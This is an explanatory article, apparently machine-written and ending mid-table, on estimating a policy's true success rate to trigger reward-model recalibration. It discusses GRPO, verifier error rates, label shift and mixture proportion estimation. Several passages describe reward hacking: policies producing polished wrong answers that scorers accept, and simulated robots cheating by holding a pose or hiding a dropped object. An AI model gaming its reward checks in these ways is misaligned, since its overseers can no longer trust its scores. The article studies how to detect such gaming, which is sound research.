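# Tracking how often a policy succeeds as a signal for reward model recalibration

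## The reward model, the policy and the success rate

Success-rate tracking is a proposal for maintaining the automatic scorers that developers use to train large language models. As a model trains, the share of its outputs that are truly good changes, and the scorer's mistakes may change too. Developers would keep estimating that share and treat a large change in it as a possible reason to adjust the scorer. The idea goes back to Xu and Denil (2019), who wrote in *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning*, a paper on training simulated robots, that "perhaps a running estimate could be maintained".

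### Training against a reward model

In reinforcement learning, a model produces an output, receives a score, and changes so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. A round of training starts with a prompt, such as a mathematics problem. The model writes a complete answer, including its working. This output is called a rollout, and a reward model scores it. An update then adjusts the language model's weights based on the score, and the next round begins with the slightly changed model.

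The policy is the model being trained. It can produce a different rollout each time it is given the same prompt, so we can think of it as a probability distribution over outputs for each prompt. Training moves probability from some outputs to others.

"Reward model" here means any automatic scorer that supplies the training reward. Some are programmed checks that compare a final answer with a key or run code against tests. Others are language models prompted to act as judges. A third kind learns to score from data, and *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual methods. When annotators have marked whole solutions right or wrong, the reward model learns to predict the mark. When they have only said which of two solutions they prefer, it learns to give the preferred one the higher score. Training on preferences constrains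 only the difference between two scores, so a score of 3.1 from such a model has no fixed meaning until somebody chooses a threshold. Many papers call some or all of these scorers "verifiers". Most of what follows uses the simplest case, where the reward model accepts a rollout (score 1) or rejects it (score 0).

How the score becomes an update depends on the algorithm. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the report on an open language model for mathematics, introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the algorithm that matters most here. Earlier methods trained a second network, typically about as large as the policy, to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO drops that network. It samples a group of rollouts for the same prompt, scores them all, subtracts the group's mean from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the rollout's advantage. The update makes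 rollouts with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable.

If the reward model accepts one rollout in a group of four, the scores are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.43. The accepted rollout gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.43, or about +1.73, and each rejected one gets about −0.58. If three of the four had passed, each pass would have received about +0.58 and the one failure about −1.73. If all four receive the same score, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the prompt. This happens often. In one set of runs in *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), 57% of the groups of eight had either all answers right or all wrong.

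Even if the one accepted rollout in the first group was wrong, its advantage is still +1.73. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of reward errors, notes that GRPO amplifies whatever the checker accepts, including mistakes.

### Counting good and bad rollouts

Suppose a policy produces 1,000 rollouts, and somebody with a great deal of patience works out which of them are truly good.

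| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 360 | 40 | 400 |
| Bad | 120 | 480 | 600 |
| Total | 480 | 520 | 1,000 |

The success rate, s, is the share of rollouts that are truly good. Here it is 400 of 1,000, or 40%. The pass rate is the share that the reward model accepts, here 48%. Training dashboards plot the pass rate, which is easy to mistake for the success rate. The pass rate depends on the success rate and on both kinds of reward model error, and the next section works through the formula.

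The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of good rollouts that the reward model accepts, 360 of 400, or 0.90. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of bad rollouts that it accepts, 120 of 600, or 0.20. Precision is the share of accepted rollouts that are good, 360 of 480, or 75%. The other 120 accepted rollouts are hacks, which are bad rollouts that the reward model accepts, whether or not the policy intended this. Training can reinforce hacks because the reward model accepts them.

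TPR minus FPR is Youden's J, here 0.70. It measures how well the reward model separates good rollouts from bad ones, and is 1 for a perfect scorer, 0 for random scoring and negative for a scorer that favours bad rollouts. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analysed GRPO with a simplified policy and a scorer that makes errors at random. They showed that the average advantage of good rollouts exceeds that of bad ones by J divided by the standard deviation of the scores, which is 0.70 / 0.50, or 1.4, with the counts above. In this model, bad rollouts die out when J is positive, though slowly if J is small, and take over when J is negative. When J is zero, the policy drifts. They then trained a 3-billion-parameter model on Python tasks with artificially corrupted rewards, and accuracy on held-out problems rose or fell according to the sign of J, as predicted.

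Random errors do less harm than errors that depend on something in the policy's output, such as a stock opening phrase, because the policy can learn to cause the second kind. Real scorers make both kinds, and error rates vary widely between scorers. In one comparison in Gupta and Joshi's survey, a programmed checker wrongly rejected 10.4% of correct answers to a standard set of mathematics problems and accepted no incorrect ones, for a J of about 0.90. A language-model judge on the same problems rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of incorrect ones, for a J of about 0.50.

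### What counts as good

All of these quantities depend on someone's decision about which rollouts are good, and that decision is difficult because a model can reach the right answer by unsound reasoning. *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways in which a language model did this. It illustrates one with a pupil who cancels the 6s in 16/64 and gets 1/4, which is correct. In another, the model flounders for several lines and then writes down the correct answer with no derivation, possibly because it memorised the answer before the training in question. Mang, Chen and colleagues also tested leading 2025 models on 32 questions that a small model had only ever answered correctly by bad reasoning. Reasoning was unsound in 4 of 29 cases for GPT-5 and 12 of 25 for o4-mini. The questions were chosen to provoke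 unsound reasoning, so the rates are weak evidence of how often it occurs in ordinary use.

Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *FAPO*, give a better idea of the ordinary rate. In three models, 20% to 40% of the rollouts with correct answers contained flawed reasoning, according to a separate language model used as a judge. When they then trained one model with reinforcement learning, the flawed share stayed near 30% while accuracy rose.

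Applying 30% to the table makes 120 of the 400 good rollouts count as bad, which lowers the success rate from 40% to 28%. A reward model that looks only at final answers would accept those 120 at the same rate as other correct answers. Its precision falls from 75% to about 53%, its FPR rises from 0.20 to 0.32 and J falls to 0.58, although neither the policy nor the reward model has changed.

Either definition is defensible. A user who only wants the answer may not care how the model found it. Ding and colleagues found that flawed rollouts speed up early learning, and that penalising them from the start slowed gains at first but produced a better model later. For tracking, consistency matters more than which definition is used. While the flawed share holds at 30%, the strict success rate is 0.7 times the lenient one and the two curves rise together. Once training starts to discourage flawed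 reasoning, the curves stop moving together, and a monitor that switched definitions halfway would register a change that never happened.

### Why training does not show the success rate

An ordinary training run provides only the bottom row of the table, 480 accepted and 520 rejected. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, proved that the rest cannot be recovered from the other data a run produces. ("RLVR" is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, meaning training against an automatic check.) They compare two runs with the same prompts, reward model, starting policy and algorithm. Every accepted rollout is good in the first run, but some are wrong in the second. The updates depend on correctness only through the scores, so both runs generate the same rollouts, scores and gradients with the same probabilities. Any alarm computed from that record must therefore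 go off equally often in both, so its detection rate equals its false-alarm rate, however much the developer logs.

The proof assumes that the reward model never rejects a good rollout. Without that assumption, the 520 rejections are also ambiguous, because some of them could be good rollouts.

The theorem rules out an estimate from the training record alone, but not one that also uses outside information. A developer may have reference successes, which are examples known to be good, such as expert demonstrations, or may have measured TPR and FPR separately. The developer may also run a spot audit, in which a person or a more compute-intensive program checks a sample of the rollouts. Each of these sources requires different resources and assumptions.

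Experimenters can often measure the true success rate because they choose tasks that have an answer key and hide the key from the reward model. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* used the key to label all 25,600 rollouts of each run, and the average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below true accuracy for all 100 steps. Such runs are useful for testing an estimator, but a developer with a key for every task wouldn't need one, because they could use the key as the reward.

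### Recalibration, retraining and the proposed loop

A reward model that is accurate at the start may become less accurate during training, because it learned from one population of outputs and the policy drifts towards another. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) argues that if a fixed reward model cannot represent human judgement exactly, training may miss the best policy even with unlimited data. Gupta and Joshi cite a measured case, outside reinforcement learning, in which a checker with no answer key correctly rejected 68% of bad outputs from weak generators but only 17% from strong ones, so its FPR rose from 0.32 to 0.83.

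A developer can repair a reward model in two broad ways, by recalibrating it or by retraining it. Recalibration adjusts the model's scores or its acceptance threshold without changing its weights. If only half of the rollouts that score 0.8 turn out to be good, the developer can rescale their score to 0.5 or raise the threshold. Retraining refits the weights on newly labelled examples. It takes more work, and it can change which of two rollouts scores higher, which simple rescaling cannot do.

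The proposed loop joins these pieces:

1. Estimate the current policy's success rate from fresh rollouts and some outside information.
2. Compare the estimate with an earlier one, ideally from a time when the reward model was known to work.
3. Raise an alarm if the change is too large to put down to chance.
4. Repair the reward model, record a new baseline and carry on training.

The difficulty with step 3 is that training is meant to raise the success rate, so a change in the rate cannot by itself show that something has gone wrong.

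As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a test of the whole loop on a large language model with the success rate as the trigger. Progress on the individual parts has been uneven. For estimation, Gupta and Joshi describe a method that sends about 10% of a checker's rejections to a small second model during training to keep a running estimate of wrongly rejected answers. They still list measuring errors on the policy's own changing outputs as an open problem, because nearly all published error rates come from fixed sets of outputs.

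Alarms have had less testing. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examined whether a detector could identify when hacking began. Comparing only the first and last versions of a policy was enough to show that hacking existed, but it did not distinguish when a shortcut first appeared from when it became obvious. In one case, the detector reported the wrong onset with high confidence.

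Repairing the reward model is the most familiar part, though developers usually do it on a schedule and don't wait for a warning signal. *DeepSeekMath* describes retraining the reward model in rounds on the policy's latest rollouts, with 10% older data mixed in, because the old model "may not be sufficient". *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) also follows a schedule, interleaving reward model updates with policy updates throughout training.

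Two studies from October 2026 do connect a trigger to a correction. In *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators*, Chen and Pan (2026) studied image generators that grade their own pictures. When a frozen copy of the grader disagreed strongly with a copy that was still changing, their controller obtained scores from outside judges and used them to correct the rewards. It had outside scores for one rollout in sixteen, yet it beat a comparison method that had them for every rollout. The controller did not use the success rate as a trigger.

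The other study, *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* (Cieślak and Łubiński, 2026), is discouraging. It simulated a loop that refreshes a checker whenever its measured ability to separate successes from failures drops by 0.05. The task was to design software that processes heart recordings, and the checker enforced limits on memory and speed. The measured drop triggered a refresh in all four settings, although the checker was still enforcing the limits perfectly. The refresh cut the checker's score from 1.000 to 0.719, on a 0-to-1 scale where 0.5 is chance, and more designs broke the limits afterwards. The checkers were small, and the study did not go on to train a policy against a refreshed one.

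## What a changing success rate does to a fixed reward model

The pass rate combines two groups of rollouts. Good rollouts make up a share s of everything the policy produces, and the reward model accepts a fraction of them equal to its TPR. Bad rollouts make up the other 1 − s, and it accepts a fraction of them equal to its FPR. Therefore:

pass rate = TPR × s + FPR × (1 − s)

For the 1,000 rollouts counted earlier, this gives 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.48, which matches the 480 acceptances. Precision is the good group's part of that sum:

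precision = TPR × s / pass rate

A training run reports the pass rate. TPR, FPR and s are all unknown, and one number cannot determine three.

### Two explanations for one pass rate

Suppose the policy succeeds 20% of the time, and the reward model has a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.1. The pass rate is 26%. After some training it has climbed to 58%, and the developer wants to know why. Here are two possible explanations:

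| | Start | Story A | Story B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| TPR | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| FPR | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Pass rate | 0.26 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Precision | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.31 |
| Youden's J | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.40 |

The pass rate is the same in stories A and B, but the reward model has become worse only in story B. In story A, the policy has learned to solve three times as many problems, and 93% of accepted rollouts are good. In story B, the policy solves no more problems than before, but the reward model now accepts half of the bad rollouts, so only 31% of accepted rollouts are good.

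If TPR is still 0.9, any success rate from 0 to 64% can produce a pass rate of 58%, given a suitable FPR. If TPR is also unknown, any success rate is possible, because a reward model that accepted 58% of rollouts at random would produce that pass rate for every policy. A developer who has measured TPR and FPR can solve the equation for s, but the answer is right only if those rates haven't changed.

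### Label shift and changed error rates

Story A is an example of label shift. The proportions of good and bad rollouts have changed, but the rollouts in each group still resemble earlier ones from that group. A fixed reward model scores similar rollouts the same way, so its TPR and FPR don't change.

FPR can change in story B even though the reward model is fixed, because FPR is an average over the bad rollouts the policy currently produces. Suppose every bad rollout contains either a clumsy mistake, which the reward model always rejects, or a polished one, which it always accepts. At the start, 800 of every 1,000 rollouts are bad and 80 of those are polished, so FPR is 0.10. If the number of polished rollouts rises to 400 of the 800, FPR rises to 0.50.

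Training shifts the mix of mistakes toward polished ones that the reward model accepts. These earn the same reward as accepted correct answers, so the update makes them more likely, while clumsy mistakes become less likely. Label shift is therefore most plausible when the reward model's errors have little to do with the content of the rollout.

In story A, the developer can keep training the policy because the reward model still separates good answers from bad ones as well as before. If its scores serve as probabilities, they may need adjusting to the new success rate. In story B, the developer needs fresh labels on current rollouts and probably has to retrain the reward model, because rescaling can't separate a polished mistake from a correct answer with the same score.

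A developer who mistook story B for story A might raise the reward model's scores to match a policy that only appeared to have improved, even though 69% of accepted rollouts were bad. The opposite mistake wastes labels and can damage a working reward model, as the unnecessary refresh did in Cieślak and Łubiński's simulation.

### Whether the policy keeps improving

A worse reward model does not necessarily stop the policy from learning. Rad and colleagues derived an equation for how the success rate on a single prompt changes under GRPO. They wrote it for the share of bad rollouts, and in terms of the success rate it becomes:

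ds/dt = η × (J / σ) × s² × (1 − s)²

The left-hand side is the speed at which the success rate rises. η is the learning rate, and σ is the standard deviation of the scores, which for accept-or-reject scoring is the square root of pass rate × (1 − pass rate). J / σ is the average gap in advantage between good and bad rollouts. The other factors come from two steps. The average push on the log-odds of success is this gap times s(1 − s), since the policy learns little when nearly all its rollouts are good or nearly all are bad. Converting the change in log-odds to a change in probability multiplies it by s(1 − s) again.

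Every factor except J is positive, so the sign of J sets the direction of learning. In the example, the speed is about 0.047η at the start, 0.093η in story A and 0.021η in story B. The equation predicts that the policy in story B will keep improving, at a little under half its original speed.

The derivation assumes that errors are random, so a rollout's chance of acceptance depends only on whether it is good. It also assumes small updates, fresh rollouts from the current policy, and a starting success rate above zero, because training has nothing to reinforce if the policy never solves a problem. The version above treats all good rollouts as one kind and all bad ones as another. Allowing several kinds of each adds a factor that affects the speed of the change but not its direction.

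The equation also omits the KL penalty, which is commonly added to discourage the policy from moving far from a reference model. With the penalty, the success rate settles at an intermediate level, above the reference model's if J is positive and below it if J is negative. A fall in J can then lower the success rate that training eventually reaches, as well as slow progress.

Rad and colleagues' coding experiment used 10,239 Python problems, with eight rollouts per prompt and no KL penalty. They ran the unit tests and then flipped some verdicts to produce chosen values of TPR and FPR. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of 594 held-out problems on the first attempt. These are the averages over five runs after 1,410 steps:

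| J | TPR | FPR | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.16% |

The results follow the order of J, with a sharp collapse at −0.1. They give less support to the claim that random errors delay learning without changing the final performance, because every run with errors still trailed the clean run when training stopped.

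The two runs with J = 0.3 also differ, with false acceptances doing more harm than false rejections. Rad and colleagues connect this to their formulas for late training, but those formulas favour the run with only false acceptances, which did worse. The main equation explains the difference better. At a success rate of 12.8%, σ is about 0.19 for the run with only false rejections and 0.44 for the run with only false acceptances, so the first should start out more than twice as fast.

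A positive J does not always prevent collapse, even when errors are random. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, collapsed when 30% of its rewards were flipped, which gives a J of 0.4, as in story B. In the same experiment, Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, withstood flips on 40% of questions and scored 72% on a standard mathematics test, compared with 76% with clean rewards.

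The prediction no longer holds when the reward model's errors depend on the rollout's content. Suppose story B arose because half of the bad rollouts became polished mistakes. The reward model accepts all of these but only 90% of good rollouts, so polished mistakes have an average advantage of +0.85, compared with +0.65 for good rollouts. At first, both become more common as clumsy mistakes become rarer. Once the clumsy mistakes are gone, every remaining bad rollout is polished, so FPR is 1 and J is −0.1. The earlier J of 0.4 was accurate when measured, but it did not predict the direction of training.

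Something similar happened in the arithmetic experiments of *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), where errors that depended on the answer drove FPR close to 1. A checker that started with a lower FPR than another produced a worse policy.

### Evidence that error rates move

Rad and colleagues note that TPR and FPR may drift as a policy trains, but their experiments held both constant. Gupta and Joshi cite figures on drift for a checker whose FPR rose from 0.32 to 0.83. The figures come from *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025), in which 15 language models solved problems and then judged the solutions without an answer key. To make the comparison fair, the researchers measured error detection only on problems that every solver had got wrong at least once in 64 attempts.

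One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics solutions by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by Qwen3-32B, a much stronger solver. Even if it had accepted every correct solution by Qwen3-32B, its J for that solver would have been only 0.17. Nearly all the judges showed the same pattern. Weak solvers often contradicted themselves or made other obvious mistakes. Strong solvers tended to make one mistake early and reason consistently from it, so their wrong solutions read well.

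TPR rose slightly with stronger solvers but fell on harder problems. Zhou and colleagues found that judges often work out their own answer and compare it with the solution, so a judge that gets a hard problem wrong may reject a correct solution. Gupta and Joshi reported that judges rejected 49% of correct solutions in the hardest quarter of the problems and 0.6% in the easiest. A policy that begins to solve hard problems could therefore lower the reward model's average TPR.

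These comparisons are between different models, and a single policy may change less during training than an 8-billion-parameter model differs from a 32-billion-parameter one. Chen and Pan, however, followed their self-grading image generators through training and compared the scores from a frozen copy of the grader with those from three outside scoring models. The rank correlation between the frozen grader's scores and the outside scores fell from 0.76 to 0.18 as the policy moved away from its starting point. The pictures also got worse, dropping 7.6 points on a test of whether they matched their prompts.

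Chen and Pan also tested the frozen grader on the same set of good and bad pictures at every checkpoint. It ranked them equally well each time, because neither the grader nor the pictures had changed. A developer who tested a reward model only on a fixed validation set would therefore have missed the problem. Retraining the grader on its own judgements of new pictures helped only briefly, and less each time.

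Gupta and Joshi report a less clear-cut case from training on medical questions, where a judge credited answers for meeting items on a checklist. With a weak judge, the share of new credits that were wrong grew from 39% to 65%. This share can grow without any change in the judge's error rates if the policy makes the genuine improvements first and has fewer left to make. But it did not grow with a stronger judge, which suggests that the weak judge was at least partly responsible.

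### Evidence that they can hold steady

Some reward models have flaws that the policy doesn't make worse during training. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained small language models on 250 Python tasks whose original tests, about three per task, let some wrong programs through. Parallel runs used about a hundred tests per task. The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points, but after 400 steps, models trained with the two sets of tests differed by only 0.20 points on held-out problems.

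The share of false positives was already at its long-run level in the first training steps. It stayed flat in two model families and declined in a third, and it did not grow when Zhang doubled the length of training. Untrained models already wrote the same wrong programs, so the policies seem to have been rewarded for old mistakes without discovering new ones. About half of the apparent false positives in the main experiment were artifacts of the stricter tests rather than real mistakes. The models had at most 1.5 billion parameters and the tasks were short, so larger models might find more to exploit.

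The FPR can rise even when false positives stay a constant share of all rollouts. This happens when bad rollouts become rarer, because the same share of false positives then means the reward model is accepting a larger fraction of the bad rollouts.

For a learned judge, the best evidence of stability comes from *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026). Its judge outputs the probability that an answer is right. The researchers wanted those probabilities to stay calibrated, so that about 80% of the answers scored 0.8 would be right. They fitted two parameters to 1,024 labelled answers from four other models, froze the judge and trained a 1.7-billion-parameter policy for 100 steps. They sorted the policy's rollouts into ten bins by score and compared the average score in each bin with the share of right answers. The average gap was 0.074, about half that of a more conventional judge built on the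 same underlying model.

The policy's accuracy on a held-out mathematics test rose from 72.2% to 76.8%, almost the same as that of a policy trained on the answer key. This is encouraging, but a gain of under five points is a weak test of whether calibration holds as the success rate changes. The result also comes from a single run on mathematics, with a judge about 15 times larger than the policy.

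A second run used only the 1,758 problems that the policy mostly failed, and the same calibration produced scores that were too high: they averaged 0.28, but only 17% of answers were right. The judge's false positive rate (FPR), the share of wrong answers it accepted, stayed at 9% to 10% throughout training. The judge accepted 65% of right answers, so by the precision formula only about 58% of accepted answers were right. A judge with a low FPR can still accept many wrong answers when most rollouts are wrong.

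A change in the success rate could explain much of the miscalibration. Of the answers used to calibrate the judge, 36% were correct. Its scores were slightly too low on the full set of problems, where the policy probably succeeded more often than that, and too high on the hard problems, where it succeeded less often. Scores calibrated to one success rate would show these same errors at other rates, even if TPR and FPR stayed the same. Harder problems may also have made the judge less accurate, and the study did not separate the two effects.

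The evidence for drift is therefore strongest when a learned judge scores a policy that has changed a lot. Gupta and Joshi consider drift still a hypothesis for checkers that have an answer key or a set of tests.

### Errors that do little harm

Even when error rates do rise, the damage depends on which outputs the reward model gets wrong. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) studies this mathematically for a simplified policy with one prompt and exact updates. In the simplest case, the push on an output equals its probability times its advantage, which here is its score minus the average score.

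Some reward model errors are harmless because the output still scores below average. If a bad answer deserves 0 and gets 0.1 when the average is 0.5, training still makes it less likely. Other errors are harmless because the policy almost never produces the output. But the proven guarantee for rare outputs weakens quickly as training gets longer, so an error that is safe to ignore in a short run may matter in a long one. With accept-or-reject scoring, rarity is the main protection, because a falsely accepted rollout scores above average unless every rollout passes.

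An error in the reward model can even help training. Suppose a policy gives a mediocre answer worth 0.5 on 60% of attempts, an excellent answer worth 1 on 5%, and a worthless answer otherwise, for an average score of 0.35. Training pushes each answer's probability up or down by its frequency times the gap between its score and the average. The push on the mediocre answer is 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.09, nearly three times the push of 0.03 on the excellent one, because the mediocre answer comes up so often. Shang and colleagues proved that a policy can get stuck around such answers for an arbitrarily long time. If the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre answer 0, the average drops to 0.05, the mediocre answer becomes less likely, and the push on the excellent one rises to about 0.05.

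Shang and colleagues used these ideas to design measures of reward model accuracy that give more weight to harmful errors. In experiments with language models, the new measures usually predicted the quality of the trained policy better than ordinary ranking accuracy did, but the correlation was sometimes weak.

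## Estimating the success rate from known successes and unlabelled rollouts

Suppose a developer has a few hundred solutions known to be correct and several thousand new, unchecked rollouts. If good rollouts resemble the known solutions and bad ones do not, the developer can estimate the success rate from the share of rollouts that do. Statisticians call this problem mixture proportion estimation (MPE). The robotics work that suggested tracking the success rate treated it as a setting, whose value researchers chose by trial and error.

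### Positive-unlabeled reward learning

Xu and Denil started from a fault in adversarial imitation learning, which trains a policy from demonstrations alone. A classifier called the discriminator learns to distinguish the expert's behaviour from the policy's, and the policy receives reward for behaviour that the discriminator classifies as the expert's.

This training treats every rollout as a bad example. That is nearly accurate at first, when the policy moves at random. Later, some rollouts are as good as the demonstrations, but the discriminator is still trained to class them as bad. Because behaviour no longer distinguishes these rollouts from the demonstrations, the discriminator may come to rely on irrelevant details such as lighting. It then gives low rewards to everything the policy does.

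Xu and Denil proposed treating the rollouts as an unlabelled mixture of successes and failures. Learning a classifier from known positives and such a mixture is positive-unlabeled (PU) learning. The difficulty is that an ordinary classifier needs labelled examples of both kinds. Its loss is:

loss = s × L₁(good) + (1 − s) × L₀(bad)

L₁ is the average penalty on a set of examples that the classifier should accept, and L₀ is the average penalty on a set that it should reject. Nobody has a labelled set of bad rollouts, so L₀(bad) is unknown. But the rollouts are a mixture of good and bad, so:

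L₀(rollouts) = s × L₀(good) + (1 − s) × L₀(bad)

Solving for the last term and letting the references stand in for the good rollouts gives a loss that a developer can compute:

loss = s × L₁(references) + [L₀(rollouts) − s × L₀(references)]

The bracketed term replaces the penalty on bad rollouts. In the first section's example of 1,000 rollouts, s is 0.4, and the classifier accepts 48% of all rollouts and 90% of good ones. If each mistake has a loss of 1, the bracketed term is 0.48 − 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.12. This matches the direct count, since 120 of the 1,000 rollouts are bad but accepted.

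Getting the right answer requires knowing s. If s is set to 0.2, the bracket is 0.30, and training would push the classifier to reject too much. If s is set to 0.6, the bracket is −0.06, which is impossible for a penalty. A large neural network can also make the bracket negative by memorising its training examples. Xu and Denil therefore used a version of the loss from Kiryo and colleagues (2017) that stops the bracket from falling below a floor at or near zero.

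### The robot experiments

The experiments used three simulated tasks: making a two-legged figure walk, and making a robot arm lift a banana-shaped object or stack one block on another. The discriminator learned from 50 demonstrations for walking and lifting and 200 for stacking. Every method learned to walk. On lifting, the basic adversarial method failed because its discriminator overfitted from the start. A heavily regularised version learned the task, but the PU version learned faster and came close to the expert. On stacking, which was harder, the regularised discriminator began to overfit after about 10 million steps. The PU version beat it by a wide margin but did not match the expert.

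In these experiments, Xu and Denil fixed s at 0.25 for walking, 0.5 for lifting and 0.7 for stacking. They also tried other values on the lifting task. The discriminator classed both held-out demonstrations and held-out failures as failures when s was too low, and as successes when it was too high. A value of 0.5 sorted them correctly and produced the best policy. They noted that a fixed value is not strictly correct, because the true share should rise as the policy improves, so they suggested a running estimate.

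As the lifting policy improved, the discriminator classed more of its rollouts as successes, and by the end the share was close to 0.5, the value Xu and Denil had set for s. The loss pulls the share towards s, so this result doesn't show that the discriminator found the true share by itself. If the discriminator accepts every reference, the bracket is roughly the share of rollouts it accepts minus s. Training lowers the bracket while it is positive and raises it again if it drops below the floor. Xu and Denil write that the loss "encourages some proportion of the unlabeled data to be labeled as positive".

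The match at 0.5 therefore comes mostly from setting s to 0.5. Tests with other values of s support this, since the discriminator's outputs rose and fell with s. The rise during training is better evidence, because s was 0.5 throughout and cannot explain why the share started lower. Testing the final level would require a count of true successes, which a simulator could provide.

Xu and Denil also used PU learning to protect an ordinary reward model from exploitation. The known positives were the states on which they had trained the reward model, and a discriminator cancelled the reward for any state that looked too different from these. Policies trained without this protection cheated. A walker held a walking pose without moving, and one arm dropped the object while its gripper was out of the camera's view. The protected lifting policy did about as well as one trained on the true reward.

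In this second use, the unknown share is the proportion of states on which the reward model is reliable. An estimate of that share might be a more direct signal for recalibration than the success rate, because the share should fall as the policy moves away from the reward model's training data.

### Later work with fixed values

Later papers on learning from demonstrations have kept the share of successes as a setting. *Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience* (Żołna, Novikov and colleagues, 2020) used 8,000 stored episodes for each of four robot-arm tasks. It set the share to 0.5 throughout, although about 25% of the episodes succeeded. The two numbers are not directly comparable, because the loss averages over single moments rather than whole episodes. The resulting policies still scored 20% to 100% higher than policies trained by plain imitation.

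*Robust Offline Imitation Learning from Diverse Auxiliary Data* (2024) and *A Simple Solution for Offline Imitation from Observations and Examples* (2023) also set the share by hand. The 2023 paper's results hardly depended on the choice, which is convenient for training a robot but means that a good final policy is not evidence that the assumed share was right.

The closest example of a changing value comes from image generation. *On Positive-Unlabeled Classification in GAN* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2020) trained image generators against a positive-unlabeled (PU) discriminator, where s is the share of generated images good enough to pass as real. The usual schedule raised s smoothly from 0.1 to 0.7. The paper compared this schedule with a faster one and with fixed values of 0.3 and 0.5 on pictures of cats. The fixed value of 0.5 gave the worst images early on and the best at the end, though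 quality fluctuated a lot. The faster schedule was worst on average.

These schedules were set in advance and did not respond to the images. No published work appears to estimate the share from data while a policy trains.

### Mixture proportion estimation

The PU loss puts an upper limit on s. In the example above, the bracket was 0.48 − s × 0.9, and a penalty cannot be negative, so s can be at most 0.48 / 0.9, or about 0.53. Other classifiers give other limits, and MPE searches for the lowest one.

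The starting point is an equation for the distribution of rollouts:

rollouts = s × good + (1 − s) × bad

The developer has samples of the rollouts and references that serve as samples of the good component, but no sample of the bad component. Suppose a policy solves geometry problems, and half of the references use coordinates while the other half use angles. Of 1,000 rollouts, 350 use coordinates, 200 use angles, and 450 are muddled and resemble neither.

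If the good rollouts have the same mix of methods as the references, half of them must use coordinates and half must use angles. Only 200 rollouts use angles, so at most 400 rollouts are good. But it could also be that only 100 of each kind are good, or none are. The two samples are therefore consistent with any success rate from 0 to 40%. *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise* (2013) gives the general argument that moving some of the supposedly good rollouts to the unseen bad component produces another valid solution.

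The data do determine the maximum, which is the smallest density ratio:

largest possible s = minimum of (share of rollouts of a given kind / share of references of that kind)

In the example, the ratio is 0.35 / 0.50 = 0.7 for coordinates and 0.20 / 0.50 = 0.4 for angles, so the maximum is 0.4. For continuous data, the same rule uses probability densities instead of shares.

The standard way to get s from this maximum is to assume irreducibility, which means that no portion of the bad rollouts is distributed like the good ones. If 150 of the coordinate solutions are wrong but every angle solution is right, the bad rollouts are 150 coordinate solutions and 450 muddles. Since they include no angle solutions, no portion of them is half coordinates and half angles, so irreducibility holds and s is exactly 0.4.

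*Mixture Proportion Estimation Beyond Irreducibility* (Zhu, Fjeldsted and colleagues, 2023) gives an equivalent condition that is easier to picture. Some kinds of rollout that occur must have a probability of being good that is 1 or arbitrarily close to 1. Angle solutions are such a kind here.

Good and bad rollouts can overlap everywhere and still meet this condition. *Class Proportion Estimation with Application to Multiclass Anomaly Rejection* (2013) gives the example of two bell curves with different centres, where the curve for the good examples is at least as wide as the other. Moving outward on one side, the ratio of good to bad examples grows without limit. But few examples fall that far out, so an estimate that relies on them may need a very large sample.

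Yao, Liu and colleagues (2020) point out in *Towards Mixture Proportion Estimation without Irreducibility* that the irreducibility assumption is hard to check, because doing so would require a sample of the bad component. For mathematics, irreducibility holds in principle, because the problem and the full text of a solution together determine whether the solution is right. In practice, an estimator uses much less information, such as one score per rollout, and right and wrong solutions can have the same score.

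### Best bin estimation

Garg, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Mixture Proportion Estimation and PU Learning*, developed a simple estimator for high-dimensional data such as images and text. Best bin estimation finds the smallest ratio with a classifier:

1. Set aside some of the references and some of the rollouts. Train a classifier on the rest to tell references from rollouts.
2. Score the held-out examples. A high score means that an example looks like a reference.
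3. For each possible threshold, divide the share of rollouts above it by the share of references above it.
4. Add a margin for sampling error to each ratio.
5. Pick the threshold with the lowest total and report its ratio, without the margin.

The margin, leaving out a small constant, is

(√(ln(4/δ) / 2n) + √(ln(4/δ) / 2m)) / share of references above the threshold

where n and m are the numbers of held-out rollouts and references, and δ is the accepted chance that the error bounds fail. With 1,000 of each and δ = 0.1, this is about 0.086 divided by the share. Here is an invented example with a true success rate of 0.40:

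| Threshold | References above | Rollouts above | Ratio | Ratio plus margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
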